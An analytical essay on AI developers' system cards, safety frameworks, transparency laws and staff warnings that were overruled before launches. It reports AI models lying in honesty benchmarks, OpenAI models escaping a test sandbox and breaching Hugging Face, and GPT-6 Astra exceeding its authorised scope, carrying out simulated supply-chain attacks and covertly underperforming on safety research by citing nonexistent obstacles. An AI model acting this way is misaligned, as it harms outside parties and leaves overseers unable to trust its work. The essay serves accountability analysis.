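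AI Lab Watch objects that a limit of 50% is far too high, especially since the remaining answers need not be honest. Grok 2, an earlier model, lied in 63% of cases and answered honestly in 14%. In the rest, it was evasive or had no clear belief. AI Lab Watch also argues that the test does not measure the danger the limit is meant to control. A model with harmful goals of its own might behave honestly whenever it suspects a test, but MASK mostly measures whether a model lies when instructed to support a conclusion.

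The second objection is more serious, because xAI could lower the limit to 10% without addressing it. A company cannot infer from a good MASK score that a model is safe from loss of control. The benchmark is still useful, because people want a chatbot to tell the truth even when a business has told it to sell them something.

xAI published the limit and Grok 4's score together, so it knew when it announced the rule that the model would pass. That doesn't prove that it chose 50% to let Grok 4 through, but the rule had not yet put any release at risk.

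The next model failed the test, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9% according to xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated 26 August. With 1,000 questions, the margin of sampling error is about three percentage points, so chance can't explain the result. xAI released the model anyway, saying the score posed no serious concern because it did not expect people to use a coding model widely as a general assistant. It also said the model had weaker dual-use capabilities than Grok 4.

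The rule that AI Lab Watch quotes does not list either argument as an exception. A company may reasonably decide that its rule is too crude for a particular product, but it should say openly that it is making an exception. A coda to the LessWrong version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* notes that xAI had not directly acknowledged breaking the framework. Outsiders could find the breach only because xAI had published both the limit and the score.

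### Cards for xAI's later models

xAI, which renamed itself SpaceXAI in 2026 after SpaceX acquired it, has since published cards for several more models, some at launch and some afterwards.

| Model | Available from | Date on the card |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Late August 2025 | 26 August 2025 |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 |
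| Grok 4.20 | 17 February 2026 (beta) | 7 April 2026 |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026, revised 17 August |

The release date of Grok 4.1 comes from a copy of xAI's news list on Longterm Wiki. For Grok 4.20, *Grok 4.20 pushes xAI's truth-first bet* (2026) puts the start of the beta seven weeks before the date on xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026). People using a beta face the same model, though xAI could say that a beta is not yet a release, as Microsoft did with the Bing preview.

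Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5 six days before the date on SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*. The evidence on Grok 4.6 conflicts. Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) claimed the day after the launch that the model had no card, but SpaceXAI's card bears the launch date. SpaceXAI is the better source on its own documents, and Forkast, a news site whose articles seem to be machine-written, may have missed the card. Still, the printed date doesn't prove when the card went online, and xAI had earlier altered the Grok 4 card without updating its date.

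SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6 is more informative than the 2025 cards. Its list of changes shows that the company corrected four sets of results five days after launch, including those on self-harm and dishonesty. SpaceXAI also disclosed some results that were worse than Grok 4.5's. For example, in one set of jailbreak attacks, the share of attacks that drew forbidden help rose from 1.5% to 3.9%.

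The card is less useful for tracking dishonesty over time. It puts the dishonesty rate for Grok 4.6 at 1.9%, but SpaceXAI had changed the grading so that replies in which the model is obviously playing a role no longer count as lies. The change is defensible, since playing a role isn't lying, but nobody can tell how much of the drop from Grok 4's 43% comes from the new grading and how much from a more honest model.

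A system card published on time can still go out of date. LatchBio, a biotechnology software company, tested Grok 4.6 after its release and reported in *Analyzing Grok 4.6 Safeguards* that the version then in service handled dangerous biology requests much better than versions it had tested earlier. SpaceXAI cited this work and also said that it tests its models' biological capabilities and safeguards before release. LatchBio's result supports the claim that the later safeguards worked, but it can't show what SpaceXAI had tested before launch.

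### GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

OpenAI and Google had also released models without cards in spring 2025, but both gave reasons. OpenAI said GPT-4.1, which it released in April, was not a frontier model and so would not get a separate card. Google described the March release of Gemini 2.5 Pro as experimental and said a card would follow when the model became generally available. It published one in April, a few weeks after the release.

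OpenAI's reason makes sense for the most extreme risks. If a new model is no more capable than one the developer has already assessed, it is unlikely to make a biological attack much easier. But a model can become more flattering or more hostile without becoming more capable, as the GPT-4o update did that same month. OpenAI, which wanted to skip the card, also decided for itself whether the model counted as "frontier".

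Google's reason is weaker. A developer may well need to finish its evaluations before writing them up, but then the public is using a model that the developer has not finished evaluating. If the evaluations were complete, calling the model "experimental" does not explain why Google could not publish a short summary.

These launches differ from Grok 4's. OpenAI and Google had published system cards for earlier models, so outsiders had some idea of how the two companies tested. xAI had never published one, and it launched Grok 4 the day after its existing model failed in public.

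### What a missing card shows

A company that launches a model without a system card may have tested nothing, tested thoroughly but published nothing, or still been testing when it released the model. These cases differ for users, but outsiders can't tell them apart on launch day.

Hendrycks's statement makes it likely that xAI ran at least some tests. He was in a position to know, and a false claim would have been risky with so many competitors watching. The July test suggests that whatever xAI did had not produced effective safeguards. xAI therefore most likely measured some of Grok 4's capabilities before launch but did little to control how people could use them, although only internal records could confirm this.

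A system card lets outsiders check a developer's assurances. Researchers can rerun the public tests it reports, such as MASK, and see whether the results agree. Critics can compare a score with the developer's own limit, as AI Lab Watch did with Grok Code Fast 1. Grok 4 launched without a card, so when Hendrycks said that xAI had tested it, outsiders could not check his claim.

Some published figures still cannot be checked. xAI's refusal test uses the company's own set of requests, so an outsider who gets a different result cannot tell whether xAI misreported its figure or asked easier questions.

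### What the law requires at release

When Grok 4 came out, no law in the United States required a system card. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 that September, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new or substantially modified model. A system card can serve as the report. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, explain how far outside evaluators took part, and publish and follow a safety framework. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

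SB 53 defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so a developer can no longer avoid the duty just by saying that a model is not at the frontier. It is less clear whether the duty covers previews, because the law exempts access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model, and a company might argue that a public beta qualifies.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes broadly similar duties and generally requires companies to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours.

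The European Union relies more on documents that regulators see. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that its AI Office can request, and to publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also run evaluations and adversarial testing, but the Act does not require them to publish a full system card. For example, SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which the company updated for Grok 4.6 on the day that model launched, describes the kinds of data used in training but not whether the model refuses dangerous requests.

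These laws would have done little about most of the failures that became public scandals. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Bing's threats and Grok's antisemitic posts fall well short of that threshold, so a company could comply without testing for either.

The clearest allegation against xAI is that it violated its own new safety policy by releasing Grok Code Fast 1, as Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. The release did not breach California's SB 53, which had not yet taken effect. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which replaced the August policy, is dated 31 December 2025, the day before the law took effect.

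Grok 4.5 launched while SB 53 was in force. Its system card is dated six days after the launch. If no earlier document contained the information the law requires, SpaceXAI published that information too late. The law doesn't require a system card, so the company may have met the requirement in another document, but it would have had to publish that document by 8 July.

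## Staff warnings overruled to meet a launch date

California's SB 53 sets a deadline for a developer's report on a new model but no minimum time for testing the model, so a company can rush the tests and still meet the deadline. In the cases below, employees objected to how their company was testing or designing a product, and outsiders learned of the objections from journalists or court filings.

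| Case | Staff concern | Launch or incident | Outsiders learn of the concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard | February–March 2023: do not launch | March 2023: public launch | April 2023 |
| Meta's companion chatbots | January–March 2024: romantic role-play involving minors | "Early 2024": launch | January 2026 |
| GPT-4o | Spring 2024: safety tests squeezed into a week | May 2024: launch | July 2024 |
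| OpenAI's 2026 models | Months before July 2026: too little monitoring during tests | July 2026: attack on Hugging Face during a test | September 2026 |

### One week to test GPT-4o

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new preparedness rules. These require tests of whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, which OpenAI defined as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severe harm to many people. The *Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that testers had compressed this work into one week despite complaints from employees. OpenAI's leaders had already set the launch date, and the company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. One of the *Post*'s three anonymous sources said, "We basically failed at the process."

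A member of the preparedness team, whom OpenAI made available on condition of anonymity, said he had told leaders, including Mira Murati, in April that time would be tight. By his account, the team then did "dry runs" for several weeks and booked human evaluators in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that testing could start as soon as the model was ready. The team also warned the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reads the risk results and advises the leaders, that the group would have limited time to analyse the results. He said a week had been enough to complete the tests but conceded that the timing was "squeezed" and that the team did not want to repeat it.

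OpenAI spokeswoman Lindsey Held denied that the company had cut corners and said it would allow more time in future. The two sides agree that the tests took a week but disagree about whether that was enough. The employees who complained expected GPT-4o to pass, but they objected that the company had treated the tests as an afterthought.

A week may be enough time to find a fault but not to fix it. Suppose a first round of tests takes four days, repeating a worrying result takes two, and retraining the model and testing it again takes ten. Three weeks is enough for all of this, but a team with one week can only confirm the problem and then has to launch with it, launch something else or miss the date.

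Murati and OpenAI's other leaders had agreed that if the tests revealed anything alarming, the company would fall back on an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The tests could therefore still change which version users received and which features it had, and OpenAI did hold back some multimedia functions at first to continue its safety work. The plan would have helped less with a fault that both versions shared, or with an ambiguous result that the advisory group needed more time to interpret.

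A fixed date can also raise the amount of evidence needed to stop a launch. Let p be the chance that a suspected problem is real, H the harm from launching with it and D the harm from a delay. Waiting makes sense if p is greater than D/H. If H is 100 and D is 10, the chance of a real problem must be above 10% to justify a delay. Promising the product for a particular day might raise D to 40, and the chance would then have to be above 40%. A tester who thinks there is a 25% chance of a problem would have enough evidence to justify a delay before the promise but not after it.

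A fallback lowers the threshold again. If the loss from swapping in the older version is only 15, a 25% chance is enough to justify the swap. OpenAI's plan therefore did more to address the time pressure than the dry runs, which only helped the team finish on schedule. The party invitation undermined the plan because, although a party is easy to cancel, employees could reasonably take the invitation as a sign that the leaders had already decided.

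The complaint came before the launch, and OpenAI's leaders knew that time for testing was short. The *Post* cites no documents, but an OpenAI representative confirmed the main fact. The complaint was not about a particular fault in the model, and the *Post* describes no later incident that the tests should have caught. The flattery of April 2025 appeared in a much later version, and more days of testing whether the model would help with bioweapons or cyberattacks would not have revealed it.

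More time before launch would help less with some risks than with others. In April 2025, OpenAI changed how its safety framework treats persuasion. An outside researcher then told Fortune (2025) that manipulation risk is hard to evaluate before deployment. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought downgrading the risk was a mistake while language models were becoming more persuasive.

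Two former employees made broader criticisms. William Saunders, a research engineer, said he noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. He resigned in February 2024, before the GPT-4o tests, so he can speak only about earlier projects. Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was better placed to know about that spring, but his post doesn't mention a particular test or result.

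### The recommendation to block Bard

Google had no launch date when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but it soon felt that it was late, and its leaders declared a "code red" in December. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation reprinted by Insurance Journal, describes what followed, based on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former workers.

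The hurry first affected the standard for release. Google scores its products in several categories to decide whether they are ready. That December, Jen Gennai, who led the group responsible for upholding the company's AI principles, told its members that they might have to compromise. Products would still need 100% on child safety, but 80 or 85% might be enough on "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias. Employees also said that the leaders expected the public to forgive faults in products that Google called "experiments". In the calculation above, the code red raised D, the loss from waiting, and the "experiment" label lowered H, the harm from a bad launch, so a doubt became less likely to stop a release.

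Google asked its staff to try Bard, its competitor to ChatGPT. One tester called it "a pathological liar" and another found it "cringe-worthy". An employee who asked how to land a plane wrote that Bard regularly gave advice that would lead to a crash, and another said its answers about scuba diving could cause serious injury or death. In February 2023, someone wrote in an internal group that Bard was "worse than useless" and asked Google not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong.

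Google asked about 80,000 employees to test Bard, according to Futurism, so some scathing verdicts were inevitable. If only one in 100 had tried it and one in 20 of those had hated it, Google would still have received 40 such verdicts. The complaints about Bard's answers on flying and diving are better evidence than the insults, because any colleague could have asked the same questions and checked the answers.

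The most serious warning came from two reviewers on Gennai's team who assessed AI products. In March they submitted a risk evaluation that recommended blocking the release of Bard, because they feared it would make false or dangerous statements and thought it was not ready even with its safeguards. Business Insider's *Two Google employees tried to stop the company from launching Bard* (2023) summarises a *New York Times* report in which people familiar with the matter said that Gennai altered the document, removing the recommendation and playing down the risks.

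Gennai replied that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the resulting analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business. They decided to go ahead with a "limited experimental launch" that included extra safeguards and disclaimers. She also told the *Times* that reviewers were not supposed to give an opinion on whether to proceed.

The two accounts are partly compatible. Gennai could have both added to the list of risks and deleted the recommendation, and her view of the reviewers' role would explain the deletion. Only a comparison of the two versions of the document could show whether she played down the risks. But if the recommendation was gone, the senior leaders may have approved the launch without knowing that the people who had examined Bard most closely wanted to stop it. A list of risks is much easier to accept than advice not to launch, since every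 product has risks and a disclaimer can cover most of them.

This warning was therefore in writing before the launch, but it may have reached the decision-makers only in part. It was specific about the kind of harm, and some of Bard's public mistakes matched it more closely than others. In an early demonstration, Bard gave wrong information about the James Webb Space Telescope, the kind of factual error the staff complained about, according to Android Authority's *Bard is 'cringeworthy' and 'worse than useless' Google employees claim* (2023). After the launch, a research group got Bard to produce misinformation on eight out of ten topics, according to Prakash (2023), in *With the right prompts Google’s Bard can easily jump its guardrails*. Those researchers were trying to get round its safeguards, whereas the employees had received bad answers to ordinary questions. Neither newspaper's account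 mentions anyone hurt after following Bard's advice on flying or diving.

Google said that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it had released Bard "conservatively, with significant caution and limits". Some employees agreed and thought Bard was safer than its competitors. Google had told users to expect mistakes by calling Bard an experiment and adding disclaimers, but it had not told them that its own reviewers advised against the release.

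The reviewers did examine Bard, but two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary at Google outside a few sensitive areas. A team in a hurry could therefore skip one, much as Microsoft skipped the safety board in India. Staff who worked on ethics also said that speaking up had become futile and that new rules had restricted the internal channels where people used to voice doubts. If they were right, a small number of recorded objections to Google's next product would be weak evidence that it was safer than Bard.

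### Objections at Meta with an uncertain date

In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to a plan for AI companions, chatbots designed for friendship or romance. He wrote that a product that let adults create romantic characters under the age of 18 was not "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the company's global head of safety, agreed. *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), a Reuters report published by DZRH News, quotes their messages from a court filing but dates the chatbots' release only to "early 2024".

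Sinha may have written his objection before the launch or shortly after it. In March, two employees discussed colleagues who were still working on romantic chatbots that under-18s would be allowed to use, which suggests that at least some features were unfinished. This does not establish that his objection came before the launch.

The messages also don't indicate that a deadline decided the matter. According to a summary of a meeting on 20 February, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wanted the company to emphasise choice and "non-censorship" and to be less restrictive than staff had proposed. Employees' messages from March say he had also rejected parental controls. But he seems to have agreed with the safety staff on Sinha's specific point. According to a message from February, he thought Meta should stop adults from having romantic exchanges with under-age characters and block explicit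 conversations with at least younger teenagers.

In April 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* found sexualised under-age characters among Meta's chatbots, and sexual role-play open to users of all ages. This closely matches Sinha's objection, but the cause may have been Meta's failure to enforce a limit that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had accepted. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused New Mexico's attorney general, who filed the documents, of cherry-picking, and said the documents showed Zuckerberg asking for these limits. The documents Reuters describes include nothing written by Zuckerberg, so his views come from other people's summaries.

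These messages became public through a lawsuit that began in 2023 over social media feeds. Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) reports that the attorney general won access to chatbot records at a November 2025 hearing, over Meta's objection that it was too late to produce them. Meta cut off teenagers' access to the companions in January 2026, days before the filing became public. A jury later awarded $375 million against the company for hiding its apps' harm to mental health, and a judge added $567 million, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. Neither award establishes when Meta's staff first objected to the chatbots.

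### E-mails about monitoring at OpenAI

The 2026 OpenAI failure happened during testing, not a chatbot launch. In July, two of the company's models used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an internal test environment, reached the internet and breached Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI had recently released one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the other, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026).

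Months earlier, two employees had e-mailed top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said that OpenAI introduced no further security measures. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, *New York Times*) revealed the exchange at the end of September 2026.

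In this case the deadline made the tests riskier. An ordinary chatbot may give its tester an unpleasant reply, but a model that can operate a computer can do damage during the test, so people have to supervise the test as well as read its results. If a company saves time on supervision, it puts outsiders at risk before it has considered whether to release the model.

The e-mails are stronger evidence than most warnings found after an incident because the reporters saw them, they predate the attack, and top executives replied to them. The published account does not give the e-mails' exact date or name the executives. Employees said that the president, Greg Brockman, and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions and that Sam Altman was not closely involved, but this doesn't establish who answered the e-mails.

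It is harder to judge how well the warnings match the attack. Containment keeps a model inside its test environment, while monitoring lets people notice what it is doing there. Better monitoring would not have closed a software flaw that nobody knew about, but it might have let staff stop the models before they reached Hugging Face, or soon afterwards. DT Next, which carries the full *Times* article, reports that OpenAI later reviewed its records and found other cases of unauthorised internet access that it had missed. This supports the employees' complaint, although nothing in the published description of their e-mails suggests that the employees foresaw an attack on another company.

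Google, Meta and Anthropic also disclosed that their models had escaped from tests and attacked other computer systems, so the executives' answer can't be the whole explanation. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who revealed the India test, told the *Times* that the company had unusually bad security and sloppy training, but that its competitors were not much better.

An OpenAI spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" and said OpenAI had slowed some development while it strengthened security in research and testing. His published remarks do not directly address the e-mails. The *Times* is suing OpenAI over copyright, which it disclosed in the article.

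*OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a later Reuters report carried by NDTV, cites five people who say that staff had been raising security concerns with leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Most of the concerns were about outsiders stealing OpenAI's secrets. In 2023, for example, the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a memo about the danger of Chinese infiltration. These warnings came early and reached the right people, but it would be a stretch to count warnings about intruders as predictions that a model would escape.

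According to Reuters, three people said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its sandboxes, the closed environments in which it tests models, and that employees often modified them without a security check. They said outside attackers could exploit this weakness, but an unchecked change could also let a model escape. Reuters does not report that anyone warned the executives about the sandboxes before July. OpenAI said it now reviews the sandboxes regularly.

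On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised security concerns. Until then, there was little public evidence that staff concerns could stop a launch at the company. By that time, its models had broken into other organisations and it had paused training of its most advanced systems, so its executives already knew what could happen if they ignored such a concern.

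## What a warning found afterwards proves about testing and sincerity

People mostly search for early warnings after a product has gone wrong. Ben Schmidt pointed out the complaint from India while Bing's hostile replies were in the news, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed dozens of OpenAI employees after ChatGPT users had come to harm. Reporters rarely investigate updates that users found unremarkable, so nobody knows how many of those were released despite similar doubts.

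Press accounts describe no harm from some warning signs, such as the rushed tests of GPT-4o in 2024 and Bard's advice on landing planes.

When a company asks thousands of employees to try a chatbot, as Google did with Bard, some will dislike it however good it is. A reporter who obtains their messages after a failure will almost certainly find criticism to quote.

### How the outcome changes people's judgement

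Knowing how the launch turned out also changes how those messages look, even to a fair-minded reader. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff describes three experiments on this effect, now called hindsight bias, in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper.

In the first, students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. They estimated how likely each of four possible outcomes had been. One group knew nothing about the result. Each of the other four groups read an extra sentence that presented a different one of the four outcomes as true, so three of those groups read a false result.

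Students who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, while those who believed the British had won gave it 57.2%. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment with four outcomes each. In all 24 comparisons, students rated an outcome as more likely if they believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

The outcome students believed also affected which facts they thought mattered. According to one sentence in the passage, the British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who believed the British had won gave this fact 5.78, compared with 4.28 from those who didn't know the outcome and 4.11 from those who believed the Gurkas had won. Similarly, a line in an old complaint can look much more important to someone who knows what the chatbot did later.

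Trying to ignore the outcome hardly helped. In the second experiment, 80 students had to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and they still overrated the reported one by 9.2 points on average. In the third, 94 students had to guess how other students who had not been told the outcome had answered, and the average gap was 8.7 points. Anyone who asks what Microsoft's staff should have made of a complaint in November 2022 faces a similar task.

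FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, lists two failed replications of the original experiments and one success, a 2021 repeat of the second experiment with 890 participants. Researchers have found hindsight bias in many other settings, so the effect is probably real, but Fischhoff's figures may not be a good guide to its size.

Learning from an outcome is sometimes justified. If thousands of users notice a fault within days, that is good evidence that a reasonable test would have found it. Fischhoff's *Hindsight bias*, a later introduction to his work, separates this sort of learning from the bias. It credits the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote, "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." She studied how critics blamed the American naval commander at Pearl Harbor for missing signals that had been buried in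 noise.

Hindsight can also make caution look foolish. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse, and no disaster followed when it released the model later that year. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to how a new company post described that launch. He argued that the post pushed OpenAI towards releasing models unless it had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Hardly any pre-launch warning about a chatbot would meet that standard.

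### Danger signs before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger exploded on 28 January 1986 after the O-rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets failed. NASA engineers had known for years that the seals were eroding. In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan compares this with the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, which followed an equally long history of foam breaking off and hitting the craft. She describes how the danger signs looked to engineers at the time.

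Some warning signs were mixed, because a flight with damage was followed by one with little or none, and the engineers concluded that they had fixed the problem. Others were so unusual that a repeat seemed unlikely. The rest happened so often that the engineers came to see them as normal. Vaughan calls this gradual acceptance the normalisation of deviance. NASA did halt flights for threats it considered clear, such as a cracked fuel duct, but its schedule left no room for a thorough study of ambiguous ones.

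Chatbot developers have also had warning signs that were mixed with good results or seemed routine. Bing's early ratings were mostly positive while hostile transcripts were circulating. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI replaced in April 2025 was already too flattering, so people who compared the update with it may have seen only a small increase in familiar behavior.

The Challenger case also includes a specific and unusual warning that NASA's managers heard before the launch. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Allan McDonald of Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recalls hearing the day before the launch that the temperature might fall to 18°F, about −8°C. He worried that the seals would not work in such cold. Thiokol and NASA held an emergency teleconference that night.

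Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that the engineers did not have enough data to persuade the managers that flying was unsafe, and the shuttle launched anyway. OpenAI's expert testers were in a similar position in 2025, with only their impressions to set against good scores. In both cases, the people with doubts had to prove that launching was dangerous, although their employer could have asked those who wanted to launch to prove that it was safe.

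The publisher's summary of Vaughan's 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, describes the launch as a disastrous mistake rather than misconduct. Vaughan rejects the idea that individuals hid bad news from their superiors. Everyone at NASA knew about the seals, but senior administrators depended on the project engineers to tell them how serious the problem was, and each review built on the engineers' earlier conclusion that it was safe to fly. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy. It doesn't excuse NASA, since she thinks both accidents might have been prevented, and the long build-up gave the agency years to act, whereas Microsoft had only eleven weeks between the Indian complaint and Bing's launch.

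### How far a doubt raises the risk

The value of a warning depends on how often similar warnings come before launches that go well. Nobody has collected those figures for chatbots, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose 10 of 100 launches go badly, and someone voices a vague doubt before 90% of the bad launches and 60% of the good ones. Suppose also that someone gives a specific warning before 50% of the bad launches and 5% of the good ones.

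| Kind of warning | Bad launches preceded by it | Good launches preceded by it | Chance of a bad launch with it | Chance of a bad launch without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague doubt | 9 of 10 | 54 of 90 | 14% | 3% |
| Specific warning | 5 of 10 | 4.5 of 90, on average | 53% | 6% |

The people deciding on launches would have seen doubts recorded for 63 of them, of which 9 failed. The chance of failure was therefore 9/63, or about 14%, for a launch with a doubt on record, compared with 10% for all launches. With a specific warning, it was 5/9.5, or about 53%, though half the failures had no such warning. An investigator who studied only the 10 failures would find that 9 had a doubt on record, and might conclude that the company ignored an obvious sign.

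The difference comes from the ratio between the two rates. Vague doubts are 1.5 times as common before bad launches as before good ones (90/60), while specific warnings are 10 times as common (50/5). Multiplying the starting odds of failure, 1 to 9, by 1.5 or 10 gives the two results.

A 14% risk justifies a delay that does a tenth as much damage as a bad launch. If a promised date raises the damage from a delay to 40% of that from a bad launch, only the specific warning justifies the delay.

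A company can also investigate a vague doubt before deciding whether to launch. Suppose it runs a short test that reproduces the fault in 80% of the launches that would go badly and gives a false alarm in 5% of the others. Among the 63 launches with doubts, the test would on average flag 7.2 of the 9 bad ones and 2.7 of the 54 good ones. A flagged launch would have a 73% chance of going badly, and an unflagged one about 3%. OpenAI can therefore be criticized more strongly for not investigating its testers' unease in April 2025 than for not delaying the launch, since the unease alone may not have justified a delay.

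Of the real warnings, Deepa Gupta's complaint from India was specific, while xAI's missing system card was only a vague warning. The doubts about GPT-4o could count as either, depending on whose account of them is right.

A developer could replace the invented rates with real ones by logging every objection before each launch and recording how the launch turned out, even if it went well. All the objections would have to be entered before anyone knew the outcome, or hindsight would affect which ones people thought worth including.

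### What each kind of source can establish

Hindsight also distorts memory. In another study, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their predictions. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that hadn't. An employee who sincerely remembers predicting a failure may have been much less sure at the time.

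Records from before the launch therefore deserve more trust than later recollections. Vaughan took this approach to Challenger. She told Times Higher Education (*Risk in the rules*) that she had used documents and archives to reconstruct how NASA made its decisions. The table ranks the sources in the chatbot cases by how well they can show that the people in charge had received a warning.

| Source | What it can establish | Whose interest it may serve |
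|---|---|---|
| 1. Leaked e-mail with a reply | What executives read, when they read it and how they answered | The person who leaked it and chose what to leave out |
| 2. Company post-mortem | Mistakes that the company admits | The company |
| 3. Sworn testimony | What a witness remembers, with a penalty for lying | The side that called the witness |
| 4. Anonymous staff | Details that no document covers | Staff defending their own part or attacking a rival |
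| 5. Archived public post | What a user reported and when | Usually nobody, if it predates the controversy |

The archived post ranks last only because it can't show who at the company read it. It would rank first as proof that a warning existed before the launch, since nobody can alter it to fit later events. Gupta's thread is excellent evidence that someone complained in November 2022, but it shows almost nothing about what the Bing team knew. The e-mails to OpenAI's executives about monitoring are better evidence of what the company knew because the executives answered them.

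A company's admission is more credible than its denial, as Microsoft's two statements about the India test show. The same applies to OpenAI's post-mortem on GPT-4o. Its admission that testers had doubts is credible, but its claim that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy calls for more caution, because it makes the decision to launch easier to defend.

Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* covers a September 2026 post in which OpenAI disclosed six incidents and a new system for reporting them faster. The company wrote that decisions about AI development should rest on evidence that outsiders "can examine for themselves". Its earlier post-mortem on GPT-4o did not meet that standard, because it summarised the testers' views without publishing their notes.

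Testimony is better evidence than anonymous accounts because the witness is named, faces questions from the other side and risks punishment for lying. But witnesses in a lawsuit may be recalling conversations from years earlier, and an oath doesn't prevent honest mistakes of memory. Several anonymous employees who agree can be more persuasive than one named witness, provided they didn't learn the story from each other.

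### Four explanations for a failed assurance

When a product fails after someone has vouched for it, the assurance may have been true but too narrow. The speaker may have believed it although nobody had checked, or may never have heard about the problem. Otherwise, the speaker knew it was misleading.

Finding an old doubt does little to show which of these explanations is correct. If most large launches have recorded doubts, both honest and dishonest companies will have some. It is more useful to know what the speaker had read, whom they had asked and how the wording changed between drafts.

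Showing that an assurance was true but too narrow requires comparing its wording with the tests behind it. Brad Smith's essay before the Bing launch is a good example. It described real work on potential harms but made no claim about hostility in long arguments. Microsoft's best defence is that it released Bing in stages because it expected surprises. That is a good answer to a charge of dishonesty, but readers of the essay could not have known what the tests had left out.

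A more recent candidate is the launch of GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls the model the world's "most intelligent and aligned model". As support, it cites a new test of whether a model will exceed its permitted scope when facing a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI's safety report also describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope.

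According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the UK's AI Security Institute ran a different test with a less flattering result: Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on. Both findings can be correct, since a model may respect limits in one situation and break them in another. OpenAI can fairly reply that it presented its figure as only one of its tests and that the institute's attacks were simulated. But a customer who read "most aligned" would probably have expected better behaviour in both tests.

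OpenAI may also have had complaints about Astra before it made this claim. Inc. Russia, a business news site, reports that developers received the first complaints in late August. The model was quietly doing poor work on AI safety research, sometimes citing obstacles that didn't exist. In later tests, it completed 10% of the items on a hidden checklist on safety tasks and 16% on capabilities tasks. OpenAI found no evidence of deliberate sabotage and suspected that safety training had accidentally rewarded covert refusals. The report does not establish whether the people who wrote the launch announcement had heard the complaints, and the tests that confirmed them may have come after the announcement.

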